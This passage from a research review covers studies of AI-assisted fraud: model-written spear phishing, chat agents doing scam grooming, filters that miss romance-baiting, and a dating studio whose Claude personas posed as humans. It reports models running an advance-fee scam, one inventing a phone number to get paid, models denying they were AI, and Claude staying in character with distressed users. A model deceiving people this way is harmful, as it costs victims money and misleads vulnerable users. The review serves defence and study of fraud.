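or roughly 35 to 73 per cent. The difference between the automated emails and the experts' emails is even less certain, because chance affects both numbers. The true gap could be almost 30 points in either direction. Heiding and colleagues describe the automated emails as "on par" with the experts' emails, but their data would also fit a model that was much worse or much better. The advantage over ordinary spam is a different matter. It is 42 points, and even the bottom of its interval is about 20.

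The experts wrote one well-judged email for their whole group of recipients, about a research project that spanned several disciplines, while the model researched each recipient and wrote to them individually. The tie therefore does not show how well the experts would have done if they had also studied each target.

A formatting error makes the experts' click rate even harder to interpret. In 11 of their 24 emails, it turned the whole end of the message into one long link. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with 5 of the other 13. The error may have made the link easier to notice, or the difference may be due to chance. If the error did help, the experts' normal click rate would be closer to 38 per cent than to the overall 54 per cent.

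The personal details seemed to matter to recipients. When participants explained their decisions afterwards, about 40 per cent of those in the two groups with model-written emails said relevant personal information had made them trust the message. About 20 per cent of the experts' group said so, and nobody in the control group did. But the control email also made a less attractive offer, a workshop that the recipient would have to pay for.

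These click rates are about five times as high as those in Braunschweig for the automated emails and about twice as high for the human experts' emails. The main reason is probably that these participants had agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails" and were expecting something from the researchers, whereas the Braunschweig staff had orders to delete suspicious messages. Click rates also vary a great deal between workplaces. Czybik and colleagues cite a study of 36,699 people at several organisations in which generic emails written by models drew clicks from more than 30 per cent of recipients at some of the smaller companies. None of these numbers can serve as the click rate of phishing in general, so comparisons within one experiment are more useful.

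### Using the same models to detect phishing

Heiding and colleagues also tested whether models could recognise phishing. They gave 381 emails to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o and asked them to rate how suspicious each one was from 0 to 100. A score of 50 or more counted as a detection. Claude caught 97.25 per cent of the phishing emails and raised no false alarms. GPT-4o did far worse, catching 15 per cent of the model-written emails that the researchers had sent to participants.

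Claude caught every one of those emails but only 81 per cent of ordinary phishing messages collected from databases and an inbox. The researchers had expected the ordinary messages to be easier to catch. Claude often cited the sender's address as a reason for suspicion, and the researchers had sent their own emails from invented domains. A detector that relies on the address would lose that clue when an offender writes from a hijacked account.

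The absence of false alarms is also weak evidence that the detector rarely flags legitimate email, because only 18 of the 381 emails were legitimate. A detector that wrongly flagged 15 per cent of legitimate emails would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting all 18 right. False alarms matter because most email is legitimate. Heiding and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1 per cent of emails are phishing. At that rate, a batch of 1,000 emails would contain about 10 phishing emails, and a detector that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the legitimate ones would raise about 50 false alarms.

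A detector's performance can also depend on the instructions in its system prompt. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports tests of models that decided on their own whether an email was phishing. Under instructions chosen to make them fail, they could miss more than 97 per cent of phishing emails. This is a worst case, but it shows that a detector that works well with one set of instructions may not work well with another.

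### When personal details help and when they backfire

Unlike the field experiments, which compared tailored emails with generic ones, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) varied how much information they gave the model about the recipient in *Engineered Persuasion*. They recruited 180 working adults in the United States and told them the emails were simulated. Each participant supplied facts about their work, and GPT-4o used those facts to write two emails at each of four levels of detail. The first level named only the workplace. The second added the person's name and job title, the third their responsibilities, and the fourth a coworker's first name and a project they shared.

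Participants gave 1,436 ratings of how convincing the emails were, on a scale from 0 to 100, and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it. The average score rose from 56.6 at the first level to 64.3 at the fourth, and the share who said they would open the link rose from 31.9 to 43.0 per cent. In the statistical models, each added level raised the score by 2.40 points and the odds of intending to click by 28 per cent. Odds are the chance of intending to click divided by the chance of not intending to, so a 28 per cent rise means fewer than 28 extra people in every hundred.

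The gain was uneven, and for intended clicks only the fourth level differed clearly from the first. Emails in which a named person mentioned the participant's coworker did best, at 47.3 per cent, compared with 31.0 per cent for emails from a department. But the model had the coworker's name only at the fourth level, where it also had information about the project, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

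Participants' explanations show why more detail did not always help. They made 329 comments about personal relevance, a third of them negative. One participant objected to an email about lesson plans: "I don't do lesson plans." Another worked somewhere with no events team. The participants had supplied the facts themselves, so these mistakes came from the model's incorrect inferences about what a person in that job would do, rather than from a bad web search.

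Tailoring a message gives the recipient more reasons to believe it, but also more details to check against what she knows. If Daniel's invitation praised Ruth's soprano and she sings alto, she would have a reason to wonder who he was. A standard concert invitation would avoid this risk because it would not mention her voice. A model that is given one or two facts and repeats them carefully may therefore do better than one that adds invented details, which would fit the results for short profiles in Braunschweig.

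Some emails contained correct facts but did not fit workplace customs. Of 62 comments about the choice of channel, 58 were negative. One participant would have looked for the document in Microsoft Teams instead of clicking a link in an email. Public profiles rarely reveal such habits, but an offender who has taken over an employee's account can learn them by reading old messages.

The survey also suggests that people are less likely to report tailored phishing, an effect that click rates don't measure. Among people who would not have opened the link, the share who would report the email fell from 37 per cent at the first level to 28 per cent at the fourth, while the share who would just delete it rose from 14 to 20 per cent. A single report can lead an employer to warn everyone else, so if people behave this way at work, tailored phishing will give defenders less warning even when the recipient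 doesn't open the link.

These results are based on what people said they would do with messages they knew were fake. The study also had no human-written emails, and no genuine ones, to compare with the model's. It is most useful for showing which details people find convincing, and Francia and colleagues do not present it as an estimate of how often people would actually click.

### Why the comparisons with humans disagree

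In the earliest tests, phishing emails written by people drew more clicks than those written by language models. Czybik and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Heiding and others in which 112 participants received emails written by GPT-4, by people, or by both together. GPT-4's emails had click rates of up to 44 per cent, compared with up to 79 per cent for emails that people wrote using psychological techniques. SecurityWeek reports that in an IBM test the same year, 14 per cent of recipients clicked on an email written by a person and 11 per cent on one written by a model.

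Hoxhunt, which sells training against phishing, has repeated the comparison over time. Its *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* reports that in 2023, 4.2 per cent of recipients clicked on messages from its human specialists and 2.9 per cent on those from the model. By March 2025, according to SecurityWeek, the AI-written messages were getting 24 per cent more clicks than the specialists' messages. Better models probably account for some of the improvement, but Hoxhunt also changed the system around them. In 2023 the model answered a single prompt, whereas the later versions were agents that the company kept refining. Hoxhunt also benefits commercially when the threat looks serious.

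Models trailed humans in 2023, matched them in 2024 and led in 2025, but in the Braunschweig experiment, published in 2026, the human expert got more than twice the models' click rate. The studies gave humans and models different tasks. In Braunschweig, a specialist researched each person and competed with models small enough to run on one graphics card, which favoured the human. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, a leading commercial model researched each person and competed with a single email that experts had written for a group, which favoured the model.

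Model-written and human-written emails may work equally well when neither are tailored to individuals. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of about 9,000 people at a large university, in which model-written emails that appeared to come from within the university worked as well as emails by communications professionals. The results for generic emails in Braunschweig were also similar, at 3.7 per cent for the model and 4.1 per cent for the human template. A model can evidently write a competent workplace notice, but offenders already had plenty of those to copy.

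So the benefit to an offender depends on what he would do without the model. If he would otherwise send everyone the same password notice, the Braunschweig figures suggest that tailoring could nearly double his clicks. If he would otherwise study each target and write with an expert's skill, using the small models would more than halve his click rate but let him reach many more people. The expert in Braunschweig spent almost twelve hours on emails that drew 24 clicks, while the models' emails drew 330.

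The evidence is much more consistent that tailoring raises clicks than it is on who writes best, although the size of the tailoring effect varies widely. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, where the control was recycled spam, clicks rose from 12 to 54 per cent. In Braunschweig, they rose from 5.9 to 10.4 per cent among people about whom public information was available. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, where the same model wrote every email and even the least detailed ones named the recipient's workplace, intended clicks rose from 31.9 to 43.0 per cent. The relative increase is smaller when the comparison email is better, which suggests that the largest increases partly reflect how bad the generic email was.

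Tailoring also serves a different purpose in phishing than in debate. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added less to political persuasion than training or better instructions did. A debater uses personal facts to choose an argument. In a phishing email, they help explain why a stranger is writing at all. A mention of Ruth's choir, for example, makes the invitation look like ordinary mail.

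### Newer models and real campaigns

None of these experiments used a model released in 2026. The newest models used for the Braunschweig emails were small ones from around the start of 2025, and the other two experiments used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Stronger models would probably make fewer mistakes about who a person is and what she does. In a small trial with volunteers, Czybik and colleagues found that ChatGPT wrote better profiles than their own models. Better models could also exceed the expert's 24.2 per cent, which Czybik and colleagues treat as an upper limit, because that figure comes from one person who had seven minutes for each email.

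Clicks are also an incomplete measure of success. Townsend (2026), in *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing*, reports on an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks which concluded that organisations should also count how many people give away their login details and how many report the message. The experiments described here recorded neither. A tailored email might draw more clicks from curious people who leave when the page asks for a password, or from people who already trust the sender and are more willing to enter one.

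The skill of a researcher's system also does not show what offenders normally send. The email security company Proofpoint wrote in *2026* (December 2026) that, despite warnings about AI and social engineering, "the reality is much sloppier". Proofpoint sells protection, so it has little reason to play down the threat. But investigators recognise a model's work most easily when it is careless, so they may be missing the best messages. Sloppy messages can also make money if enough people receive them. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, even recycled spam got a click from about one person in nine.

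## The long conversation: building trust before asking for money

Daniel can get Ruth to open a link with one message, but he needs weeks of conversation to get her savings. The slower kind of fraud draws fewer complaints but costs victims far more per complaint. In 2025 the FBI's complaint centre, IC3, received 191,561 complaints about phishing and spoofing, 72,984 about investment fraud and 23,159 about romance and confidence fraud (IC3, 2026). Investment fraud cost victims $8.6 billion, or about $118,000 per complaint, and romance fraud cost them $929 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. Phishing is not on IC3's list of the ten costliest crimes, so it must have cost less than the tenth entry's $282 million, or under $1,500 per complaint.

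These averages are rough because some investment frauds involve no friendship, and a phishing email can start a fraud that IC3 counts under another heading. Business email compromise costs about $121,000 per complaint, often with very little conversation, because the offender uses trust that already exists, while an offender who starts as a stranger has to build it.

Building a victim's trust takes a long time. *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams* (Acharya and Holz, 2024) analysed victims' reports and found that grooming typically lasted three to eight weeks in cryptocurrency investment scams and two to four months in romances that led to an investment.

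### What the weeks are for

In a long conversation, unlike a single email, Daniel can hear Ruth's objection, drop the subject and return to it later. One victim described this to Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, the most detailed study of how models might take over such conversations. The victim had turned down an offer of help with investing because it sounded risky. The scammer praised the caution, apologised, and later suggested that the victim help manage the scammer's own account instead. Then he began to talk about moving to the same city and building a life together.

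Scammers also use the conversation to decide whom to drop. Workers told Gressel and colleagues that they had to find out a target's job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few exchanges. The team then decided whether to continue, and dropped people who had little money, seldom replied or kept raising doubts. The people still talking after a month are therefore much more likely to pay than the average recipient of the first message.

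### Who does the typing in a scam compound

Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders of the scam industry in Southeast Asia and five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers divide romance-baiting into "hook" (mass outreach and screening), "line" (weeks of building trust) and "sinker" (taking the money).

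Low-level workers handle the first two stages by following detailed playbooks. One trafficking victim recalled dialogues that workers only had to copy and paste, and training in how to give the target "emotional value". Once a target trusts the persona, the worker hands the conversation to someone senior. Of the 145 insiders, 127 described systematic handovers of this kind.

The researchers used insiders' accounts and staffing data that personnel managers confirmed to work out how many people did each job in one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff. Roughly 260 people, or 87 per cent of the staff, worked on hook and line. The other 13 per cent handled the final extraction, strategy, money laundering and technical systems.

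The paper's summary claims from this count that 87 per cent of "scam labor" consists of conversational tasks ready for automation. That goes further than the count, which covers a single division and measures people rather than tasks. Those people also set up accounts and occasionally arrange a video call with a swapped face. Still, much of those 260 people's work is repetitive. They send greetings, ask the same biographical questions, retell the persona's life story, check in every morning and translate.

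Recorded scams fit this pattern. *Making Sense of Scams* (2026) examined 83 real conversations, which averaged about 638 messages, and notes that the rapport-building phase can be repetitive. It also scored how closely the two sides' messages matched in meaning. The scores were fairly stable for the first 30 rounds of the stretch it compared, then fell steadily over the last ten before the scam attempt. The conversation seems to change from small talk into something different as the scammer moves towards asking for money.

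Insiders said senior people still handle the final stage because it is short, so automating it would save little labour, and because one mistake can waste weeks of grooming. Whoever handles it must also respond to the victim's resistance as it arises while operating the fake platform. By 2025 workers were using ChatGPT daily for translation and drafting, but no insider reported a compound that had automated the whole trust-building stage.

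### A week of chat with a person and a program

To test whether a model could carry out that stage, Gressel and colleagues recruited volunteers from a university community and its networks, telling them the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day each. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods and the other, unknown to the volunteers, was an AI agent.

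Both partners followed agendas drawn from scam playbooks, though all the conversations were platonic. The agent's agenda began with icebreakers and hobbies and became more personal. On the fourth day, its persona was ill and feeling low, which was meant to invite sympathy. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app that stood in for a fake investment platform.

The agent ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model keeps no memory between requests, so the program summarised each day's chat and sent the model those summaries with the persona's life story and the latest messages. Other components timed the replies and determined whether the agent would write first after a long silence. The agent still made mistakes, such as forgetting a participant's name or introducing itself again, but participants readily accepted its excuses.

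Of the 32 people who started, 22 finished. Their overall trust score was higher for the agent than for the human partner (p = 0.007, meaning a difference at least this large would arise by chance about seven times in a thousand if people trusted both equally). They sent 70 to 80 per cent of their messages to the agent. When the agent asked them to install the app, 46 per cent did, compared with 18 per cent when the human asked.

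The trust result is fairly strong for such a small study because every participant rated both partners, but it comes mostly from warmth. The agent was clearly ahead on emotional trust (p = 0.004), which includes being able to confide in the partner, and on feelings of connection (p = 0.020). Its lead on reliability, which includes keeping promises, could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.076). Ruth might therefore enjoy confiding in Daniel but still hesitate to trust him with her savings.

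### Ten installations against four

The figures for the app are much weaker. With 22 participants, 46 and 18 per cent mean about ten people and four. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but report no test of it, and the answer depends on how many people installed both apps. Suppose all four who obliged the human also obliged the agent. Then six people installed only the agent's app and nobody installed only the human's, and the probability of a split that uneven by chance is

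2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.03.

If the two groups did not overlap at all, ten people installed only the agent's app and four installed only the human's, and the probability rises to about 0.18. Only the first result would meet the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

The requests also differed, as the human partners recommended a puzzle app and the agent recommended a productivity app, with different pretexts. The agent's persona had been talking since the fifth day about helping a friend improve the app, so participants could see installing it as a favour to someone they liked. Some may also have had more use for a productivity app. Giving both partners the same app and the same story would have removed these differences.

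The human partners chatted as part of their normal jobs, without the months of practice that compound workers get or the threats they live under, and Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers would probably do better. The agent may have won partly because it could answer within minutes all day, which would also help an offender, since people tend to write more to someone who writes back.

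Other features of the study made both partners look more trustworthy than a stranger would. They introduced themselves as members of the study team, and participants had agreed to keep talking to them. Ten people withdrew because they lacked time or interest, according to the paper. In a real scam, people who lose interest escape. Installing a harmless app is also free, so the 46 per cent is weak evidence of how many people would have sent money.

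Some of the limitations could mean that the trial understates the risk. The participants were mostly university graduates, the agent had only a week, and developers have released much stronger models since. But *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) overstates the result by calling it "direct empirical evidence that generative AI already outperforms human operators". The trial shows that an agent can pass as a person for a week and that people may like it more than a briefly trained employee, which is enough reason to take the automation of the middle stage seriously.

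Participants did have clues about which partner was an AI. After the researchers revealed that one of them was, 20 of the 22 participants picked the right one, while guessing would have given about 11 correct answers. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mainly to hindsight, since several people had had a moment of doubt and talked themselves out of it. One had asked the agent whether it was using AI to answer, and believed its reply that it was typing between work projects.

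That participant's question would not have exposed other leading models as AIs either. The researchers gave the persona's instructions to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7. They then put five questions or challenges about being an AI to each model, repeating each one 20 times. None of the 300 answers disclosed that it came from an AI.

### Why the filters saw nothing

Gressel and colleagues also tested three tools that developers can use to screen messages for harmful content. Ethics rules prevented them from sending victims' real chats to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long conversations covering the hook and line stages. Three human experts checked a random 40 per cent of them for realism. For comparison, the researchers generated tax scams, online shopping scams and ordinary chats. A conversation counted as flagged if a tool flagged any message in it.

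| Conversations flagged | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shopping scams | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The headline detection rate for romance-baiting, 0.0 per cent, seems to contradict the third row. The researchers read the flagged conversations and judged every flag to be a mistake. In one, OpenAI's tool had classed an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. The researchers did not count the flags as detections because none of them had to do with fraud.

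OpenAI's tool flagged romance-baiting far more often than ordinary chat, so something in the text set it off, perhaps only the length of the conversations. But both this tool and Perspective mainly look for abusive language, so it is unsurprising that they missed fraud of every kind. Llama Guard's results are more informative, because it caught nearly all the tax scams, which used threats and urgency, but recognised none of the romance-baiting. The test conversations stopped before anyone asked for money, so each message contained very little for a filter to detect. The experiment does not cover methods that look at whole conversations or at the behaviour of an account.

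### The dating apps that charged for conversation

In September 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* that an app studio in China had already automated most of the conversations on its dating apps. The studio ran more than 20 of these apps and advertised them as fully human. During two weeks in April, Claude played more than 4,700 personas, who talked with at least 25,000 people and accounted for about 2.36 million messages. That averages up to 94 messages per user and about 36 a day per persona.

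Users swiped through a feed with roughly three AI personas for every real person. The real people were gig workers, whom the studio paid for each message, video call and social media follow. Unlike Claude, they could appear on live video, so a user who suspected a bot might get a call with a woman from the same feed. This made the other profiles more believable too. The workers wrote little themselves, because a smaller model proposed three replies and they tapped one.

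The studio made money from the conversation itself, so it did not need a fake investment at the end. Messages and matches used up an allowance, and users bought more with in-app coins. The personas followed a fixed series of stages and deflected requests for calls and photos. Other software generated fake likes and visitors, and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot.

Anthropic found almost no sign of the fraud inside any single exchange. The standing instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, where a user knowingly chats with an invented character. The same flirtatious reply could appear in an honest app, but here it was deceptive because the user believed a person had written it and was paying on that basis. Those facts were in the advertisements and the billing system, which the model could not see. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised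 harm as it reasoned but stayed in character, including in some where a user had disclosed serious illness or acute distress.

The case is strong evidence that a model can hold thousands of such conversations at once. There is no figure for users' losses, and nobody compared the personas with human writers, so it is unclear whether Claude kept people paying for longer than human writers would have. The studio evidently thought it was still worth paying real people to handle the moments when a user wanted proof.

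### A dating agency with a chatbot at reception

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes an operation closer to the compounds' division of labour. A fake dating agency, very likely operating from Cambodia, targeted men in Indonesia. Its social media advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to Telegram.

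There, automated replies and human operators using ChatGPT continued the conversation. Once a target seemed to trust the receptionist, a "mentor" took over and pressed him to complete "missions". Each mission, such as buying a VIP card or paying a hotel deposit, required a larger payment. The scammers then invented a final fee, which they called the "kill". They had ChatGPT write daily reports that listed each target and the amount they hoped to take from him.

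The chatbot handled the most predictable part of the conversation, which was little more than a menu of choices with some flirting. People took over as the payments grew, much as the insiders had described. The scammers' own messages suggest they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. OpenAI also thinks the targeted advertisements did much to bring people in, so the chatbot receptionist's flirting may have contributed little.

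### Models that ask for the money themselves

Criminals may still use people for the final stage out of caution, because several current models will take a payment if someone sets them up to do so. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) tested ten current models on a much shorter scam. Each model played a seller giving away patio furniture, with instructions to make the buyer pay up to $70 in advance for delivery. The same model also played the buyer, as one of four characters ranging from credulous to guarded.

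Of 1,200 conversations, 737 ended in payment, usually by the third turn. Grok 4.7 refused every time, and Claude Opus 5.5 mostly agreed to let the buyer pay on delivery. Most of the other models ran the scam. In 133 conversations, the seller recognised that the sale might be a scam and still got paid. The instructions never used the word "scam", so the models had not explicitly agreed to commit fraud. Models complied less in the tests by Mai and colleagues, where some requests for help in planning fraud stated a criminal purpose.

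Three of the four buyers paid in 87 to 92 per cent of the conversations in which the seller complied. The guarded buyer, who wanted evidence that the seller was a real person who could be found, paid in 21 per cent. Some sellers invented that evidence. Kimi K3 made up a phone number in 16 conversations with the guarded buyer and was paid in all 16.

A human buyer might have rung the number, but the simulation did not allow calls. Squire set out to measure what models are willing to do, and a simulated buyer told to want the furniture gives little evidence of how many people would pay. The buyer's caution does show why a scammer would spend weeks chatting first, since someone who would refuse to pay a stranger $70 may send thousands to a man after months of hearing about his sister, his job and his bad days.

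### Voice agents

A voice on the phone can also make a scammer seem real. *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, Bowman and Kang, 2024) connected GPT-4o's voice mode to a web browser and had it attempt five types of phone scam, five times each. The agent succeeded in nine of the 25 attempts (36 per cent). In one successful call, it posed as a bank employee, obtained a password and a security code, and made a transfer on the bank's real website. Many of the failures came from mishearing a username or password. A researcher played a deliberately credulous victim, so the test measured whether the agent could carry out the steps of a scam, not whether it could persuade someone.

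In another experiment that year, *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) asked 240 participants to play employees of an invented company who had access to sensitive information. An AI agent phoned the participants, who had not been told to believe it, and got some of that information from 52 per cent of them. The figure was 77 per cent among those who had received no warning and 33 per cent among those who had received the strongest warning. The information was fictional, which probably made participants more willing to share it, and there were no human callers for comparison. The fall from 77 to 33 per cent is more informative than either figure alone, because all the groups did the same role-play.

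The largest test since then, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026), used recordings and transcripts instead of live calls. It presented scam scenarios to 4,100 American adults and asked how they would respond. Across five kinds of scam, 16.5 per cent said they would or might comply. For a call from a relative in distress, the figure reached 36 per cent. Some of the synthetic voices received ratings comparable to human ones. How persuasive the caller seemed predicted compliance better than anything else the researchers measured.

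Those percentages include people who were unsure, and saying what one would do is easier than doing it. But a frightened parent on a real call might comply more readily than someone filling in a survey. Heiding and colleagues conclude that the present danger comes from cheap automation and that the voices are not superhumanly persuasive.

Listening for an artificial voice is unlikely to protect many people. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 scam-style clips to 22 people, who did poorly at telling synthetic voices from human ones. The sample is tiny, and the listeners could not ask the caller anything. Ruth could question Daniel if he rang her, but after six weeks of messages she would probably be paying attention to what he said about his day rather than to whether his voice sounded artificial.

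## Impersonating officials, lawyers and colleagues

An impostor who poses as a police officer, a lawyer or the owner of Ruth's dental practice has to convince the victim that he is who he claims to be, but he doesn't have to be likeable, as Daniel does.

### What makes an impostor believable

Suppose Ruth has just made her last payment to Daniel when a man rings and says he is a detective. He tells her that the gold platform was laundering money and that her deposits make her a suspect. Refusing him seems dangerous because he claims to be the police. He names a police force she knows, quotes a case number and describes the steps of an investigation in the dry tone she expects. He also forbids her to discuss the case, which keeps her from ringing a friend who might recognise the scam. Her phone shows the force's real number, so the one check she thinks of making seems to confirm his story.

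A text model can write in an official tone in Ruth's language, invent plausible forms and procedures, give a reason for secrecy and draft answers to her questions. A scammer can claim to be a detective or use a familiar name without a model.

The rest of the impersonation takes other tools. The offender needs a spoofing service to put a false number on Ruth's screen, and a voice clone, a synthetic copy made from recordings, to sound like someone she has heard before. He has to forge any badge or court order, although image generators have made that easier. He has to get into the practice owner's email account to write from that address.

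An impostor's wording only has to match what the victim imagines a real message would say. The Justice Department tells the public that staff of its Criminal Division will not ask for money by text message, Signal, WhatsApp or Telegram. An impostor who does so is breaking the department's rule, but only a victim who knows the rule can notice.

### What victims lose to false officials

Between January 2025 and July 2026, IC3 received nearly 61,000 complaints about scammers posing as law enforcement or government officials, with losses of more than $1.6 billion, according to the FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026). Those figures cover all such scams, and the FBI gives no separate figure for those that used AI.

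Losses seem to be rising. IC3 put them at $797.9 million for 2025, and the total for the first seven months of 2026 was about $800 million. If the two totals cover the same kinds of complaint, the monthly rate rose by roughly 70 per cent. Better AI could be one reason, but so could more callers or more victims coming forward.

Most of these scams begin with an unsolicited phone call, so a text model may have contributed no more than a script. The FBI also gives figures for some of the stories callers tell. The averages in the last column are losses divided by complaints.

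| Story | Complaints | Losses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign police or diplomats threaten extradition or loss of a passport | 1,809 | over $140 million | about $77,000 |
| A medical practitioner's licence is at risk | 3,322 | over $37 million | about $11,000 |
| The victim missed jury duty or a court date | 6,833 | nearly $36 million | about $5,300 |
| A passport or licence is about to expire | 496 | over $348,000 | about $700 |

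The most expensive story is also one of the hardest to check. Ruth could ring the local court about jury duty and look up the expiry date in her passport. A foreign student who hears from a police force in his home country may not know whom to ask, and the FBI notes that threats from unknown officials overseas are difficult to verify. Some of these scammers wear fake uniforms and sit in mock government offices. Losses also depend on how frightening the threat is and how much money the victim has, so the table cannot isolate the effect of being hard to check.

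Callers isolate the victim so that nobody else can question the story. They refuse to speak to anyone else, keep the victim on the line throughout the scam and warn them not to tell relatives or the bank. A model can write the warning, but keeping someone on the phone for hours requires a person or a voice agent. The FBI also says that AI now lets scammers appear as officials on video calls, but it doesn't say how often this happens.

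### Messages in the names of senior officials

In May 2025 the FBI warned that offenders were posing as senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the targets were current or former officials or their contacts. The warning dated the start of the campaign to April 2025, but the FBI's later notice, *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), traced such activity back to 2023. By the time of that later notice, the impostors had posed as members of Congress and as White House, Cabinet and state officials, and had approached officials' relatives and friends.

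The impostor usually opens with a text on a subject the target knows well and almost immediately asks to move to an encrypted messaging app. There he may discuss trade policy, propose a meeting with the president or say that a company is considering the target for its board. Eventually he asks for something, such as a bank transfer, a copy of a passport, an introduction to an acquaintance or an authentication code that lets him connect his device to the target's contact list.

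In a messaging app, the target sees a name and picture that the impostor chose. The employer's filters don't screen the exchange, and colleagues don't see it. The impostor can then use the contact list to find more people to approach or impersonate. If he also takes over an account, he can send his next message from a sender the recipient knows.

Someone impersonating Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, set up a false Signal account in mid-June 2025, according to a State Department cable of 3 July described in Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Impostor Used AI, Signal to Contact Foreign Officials* (2025). The impostor then contacted at least five people by voice message and text, including three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. At least two of them received voicemails, according to KSL's *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says*. Voicemail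 suits a cloned voice because the recipient can't interrupt or ask questions.

The messages imitated Rubio's writing style as well as his voice, according to the official and the cable cited in The Nightly's *AI generated voice of Marco Rubio used in alarming impersonation campaign*. It is unclear how much the writing style helped, since a minister who had never received a text from Rubio would have nothing to compare it with.

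SC Media reports that officials described the hoax as unsuccessful and unsophisticated, and Fortune (2025) noted that there was no public evidence that any recipient had fallen for it. This is only mildly reassuring, because anyone who was fooled would have had good reason to keep quiet. Foreign ministers also have staff who can call Washington to check, a safeguard that an official's relatives lack.

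Some impostors want to silence people rather than take their money. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned an account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, who had used ChatGPT to edit progress reports on campaigns against dissidents. The reports described forging documents and impersonating US officials to intimidate critics. OpenAI does not say that ChatGPT wrote the impostors' messages, and the people running the campaigns also used AI models on their own computers.

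### Lawyers who offer to get the money back

Once Ruth realises that Daniel has robbed her, she may look for help and find a law firm that claims to recover stolen savings. In a case it called Operation "False Witness", OpenAI found a network, very likely in Cambodia, that had set up at least six fake firms of this kind. The network also impersonated real attorneys and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The complaint button on its fake IC3 website led to a Telegram account run by the scammers.

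The scammers promised to charge nothing until they had recovered all the victim's money. They then claimed to have recovered it and demanded a 15 per cent "service fee" to release it. If Ruth had lost $40,000, the fee would be another $6,000. Other victims had to pay for a consultation or put down a deposit to activate an account.

Much of what made the lawyers look real came from OpenAI's tools. The network used ChatGPT mostly for translation, sometimes asking for a reply in "American English" or in the style of a lawyer. Some accounts also used OpenAI's models to make fake attorney registration records and a fake New York State Bar Association membership card.

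The network also had the models draft confidentiality agreements to discourage victims from seeking outside help. Ruth might be suspicious if she were ordered to keep quiet, but she would expect a confidentiality agreement from a lawyer.

The scammers also claimed to work under the supervision of the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and does not recover lost savings. A lawyer would have known the claim was false, but the scammers only had to convince people who had just lost their money and badly wanted it back. Using real attorneys' identities also made the scam harder to detect, because a victim who looked up the attorney's name might find a real attorney.

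OpenAI could not verify the losses, though the scammers' messages suggest individual victims lost thousands of dollars. Other scammers use the same scheme. Between December 2023 and February 2025, the FBI (2025) received more than 100 reports of people posing as IC3 staff. Almost all of these impersonators said they had recovered the victim's money or could help recover it.

### An email from the boss

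An offender who wants an employee to pay a false invoice has to pass for a colleague. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of impersonation on 9,129 employees of a large American university. Lateral phishing is phishing from inside an organisation, usually through a hijacked account.

GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote three emails from the same instructions. One appeared to come from the recipient's supervisor and asked for information about professional development. Another came from a university address and offered solar eclipse glasses. The third came from an employee the recipient did not know and offered remote work. The researchers recorded who clicked the link and who then entered data, such as a password, on the page it opened.

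| Apparent sender | Clicked, human text | Clicked, GPT-4 text | Entered data, human text | Entered data, GPT-4 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 21.7% | 21.3% | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| University address | 6.7% | 10.3% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Unknown employee | 4.5% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.9% |

It made little difference who wrote the email, except for the eclipse message, where GPT-4 did better. Each writer produced only one eclipse email, so that result may be due more to those two emails than to a general difference between the writers.

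The apparent sender mattered far more. With both writers combined, 10.9 per cent of people entered data when the message appeared to come from a supervisor, and 1.1 per cent did when it appeared to come from an unknown employee. Half of those who clicked on the supervisor's link went on to enter data, compared with fewer than a quarter of those who clicked on the job offer.

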